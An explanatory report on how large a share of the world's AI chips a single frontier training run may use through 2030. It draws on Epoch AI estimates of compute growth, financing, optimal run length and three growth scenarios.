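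If a unit of computing cost the same in both years, which is uncertain, the two companies' compute would also grow 3.4 times, about 1.3 times as fast as the world's. Epoch AI's original growth rates of four and three times give almost the same ratio. The companies' share would reach about 26% in 2026.

Forecasts of power capacity suggest a faster rise. Some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to each have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If the added capacity is as efficient as the GB200, the two companies would together have about 12 million H100e, or a third of the projected operating stock.

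The two companies' revenue helps them pay for this. Their combined annualized revenue grew from $30 billion to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). They cannot simply take over the remaining chips, because many of those chips are committed to other customers under long-term contracts.

Total investment is growing much more slowly than the fourfold scenario requires. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Their investment was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so they will increasingly need outside money.

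Lenders seem willing to provide some of it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt for computing that Anthropic will use. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. Broadcom, which supplies them, partly guarantees $30 billion of that debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt but required 8.5% on the rest, which they would recover later if the borrower defaulted. The other $15.2 billion pays for data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity.

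Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Broadcom and its investment partners hope to support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the same debt per gigawatt, that would take about $900 billion of debt, a large test of investors' confidence. The Anthropic deals show that a leading developer can borrow to increase its share, but they are weak evidence that worldwide investment could double every year.

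### The longest sensible run

Frontier runs have raised their annual share partly by getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 each year. This cannot continue for long, because a run that starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* gives a simple model of this limit.

Suppose a developer has to finish a model by time T and chooses a starting time S. The chips and methods available at the start stay fixed for the whole run. If they improve at a continuous rate g, the useful training is

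useful training ∝ (T − S) × e^(gS)

Starting later shortens the run but improves everything it uses. The product is largest when the run lasts 1/g.

Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year and that better hardware contributes a factor of 1.35. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 per year, and the best length is 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The table compares runs with the same deadline:

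| Length of run | Useful training, compared with a 12-month run |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.71 |
| 6 months | 1.01 |
| 8.6 months | 1.07 |
| 12 months | 1.00 |
| 18 months | 0.75 |
| 24 months | 0.49 |

A six-month run does as well as a twelve-month one and uses half the chip time, so developers have good reason to end a run well before 8.6 months if they can use the chips for something else.

The estimated limit on the length of training runs depends mainly on algorithmic progress. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* calculates that with hardware progress alone, the limit would be about 43 months. Epoch AI's estimate has a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months because its inputs are uncertain. If runs keep lengthening at the same rate, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

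Epoch AI thinks real developers can also add new chips partway through a training run, so its estimate leaves out growing budgets. If budgets did matter, developers who waited to start would have more money as well as better technology, and the limit on a run's length would be shorter.

*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* disputes the model on empirical grounds. A reply published with the critique defends a limit of about a year on run length but accepts that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. On this view, the model gives an upper bound and does not predict how long any particular run will last.

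When training runs stop getting longer, their compute will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster. Without the 1.4-fold yearly increase in run length, the historical growth in compute of 4.8 times a year would drop to 3.4. Epoch AI notes that developers could respond by building larger clusters or combining several, but they would then need a rising share of the world's chips.

### Three scenarios

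The three scenarios below are arithmetic, not predictions. Each starts with a training run that uses 3% of the world's operating chips at the end of 2026, or about 1.1 million H100e. That is roughly the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest data centre. In each scenario, the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold each year.

| Yearly growth of the run's hardware | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
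| 2 times (slower than the stock) | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 2.5 times (as fast) | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 3.3 times (faster) | 4.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 9.1% |

The slow rate is an assumption, meant to represent developers who put more of their new chips into experiments or serving users. The middle rate is close to the past growth of the hardware used in frontier runs, and the fast rate matches Epoch AI's trend for the largest data centre.

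The annual share depends on the length of the run as well. These figures treat the stock as constant during the run:

| Scenario | Capacity share in 2030 | Annual share, 90-day run | Annual share, 8.6-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| As fast | 3.0% | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Faster | 9.1% | 2.2% | 6.5% |

Even in the slower scenario, an 8.6-month run would have a larger annual share than Grok 4's 0.3%. The capacity share can therefore fall while the annual share rises, if runs keep getting longer.

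The fast scenario is hard to believe because the run would need so much hardware and power. By 2030 the world would have 1.4 billion H100e, and the run would use 128 million of them. At Rubin's efficiency it would draw 36 gigawatts, about three times the power OpenAI hopes to have for all its work in 2027. The run would draw 12 gigawatts in the middle scenario and 5 in the slow one. Later chips will need less power for the same computing, but probably not so much less that the fast scenario's run would be easy to power. If the world's stock and the run's hardware both grew more slowly in the same proportion, the run's share would stay the same and it would need far less power.

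### What could push the share up or down

Hardware failures can raise or lower a training run's share of annual compute. Meta estimates that on 100,000 GPUs, effective training time would be 44% for a synchronous run and 80% for one that can continue without a failed replica. The synchronous run would therefore need 1.8 times as many chip-hours for the same training, which raises its share. But a developer who gains little from adding chips may choose a smaller run, which lowers the share. Faster chips ease the problem because a run needs fewer of them: 1.1 million H100e is only about 125,000 Rubin chips. If Rubin chips fail about as often as H100s, a run with the same number of chips can have much more computing power without failing more often.

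Training across sites would remove the limit set by the largest data centre, and Epoch AI sees it as one way to keep runs growing. But Dean thought OpenAI's data centres were too poorly connected in 2024 for a run much larger than 100,000 H100s. He still expected developers to try combining two or three sites. If they succeed, a run's share of world AI compute could rise towards its developer's total share.

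The effect of reinforcement learning on the share depends partly on what counts as a run. Dean assumed 20% utilisation for post-training and 35% for pretraining, so the same number of operations takes 1.75 times as many chip-hours in post-training. Denain and Wu include post-training in the final run, so more reinforcement learning for each released model would raise the share. But in Dean's scenario, the company keeps training one model for most of 2027. That work would have a very large annual share if it were counted as one run rather than as a separate, smaller run for each release.

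Demand from users pulls chips away from training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that a shortage is likely soon if current trends continue, especially for AI agents that work with long texts. A shortage would raise the price of serving these agents, so developers would give up more revenue by using the same chips for training. OpenAI and Anthropic could then reach a third or half of the world's compute without any single training run using a larger share of it than today.
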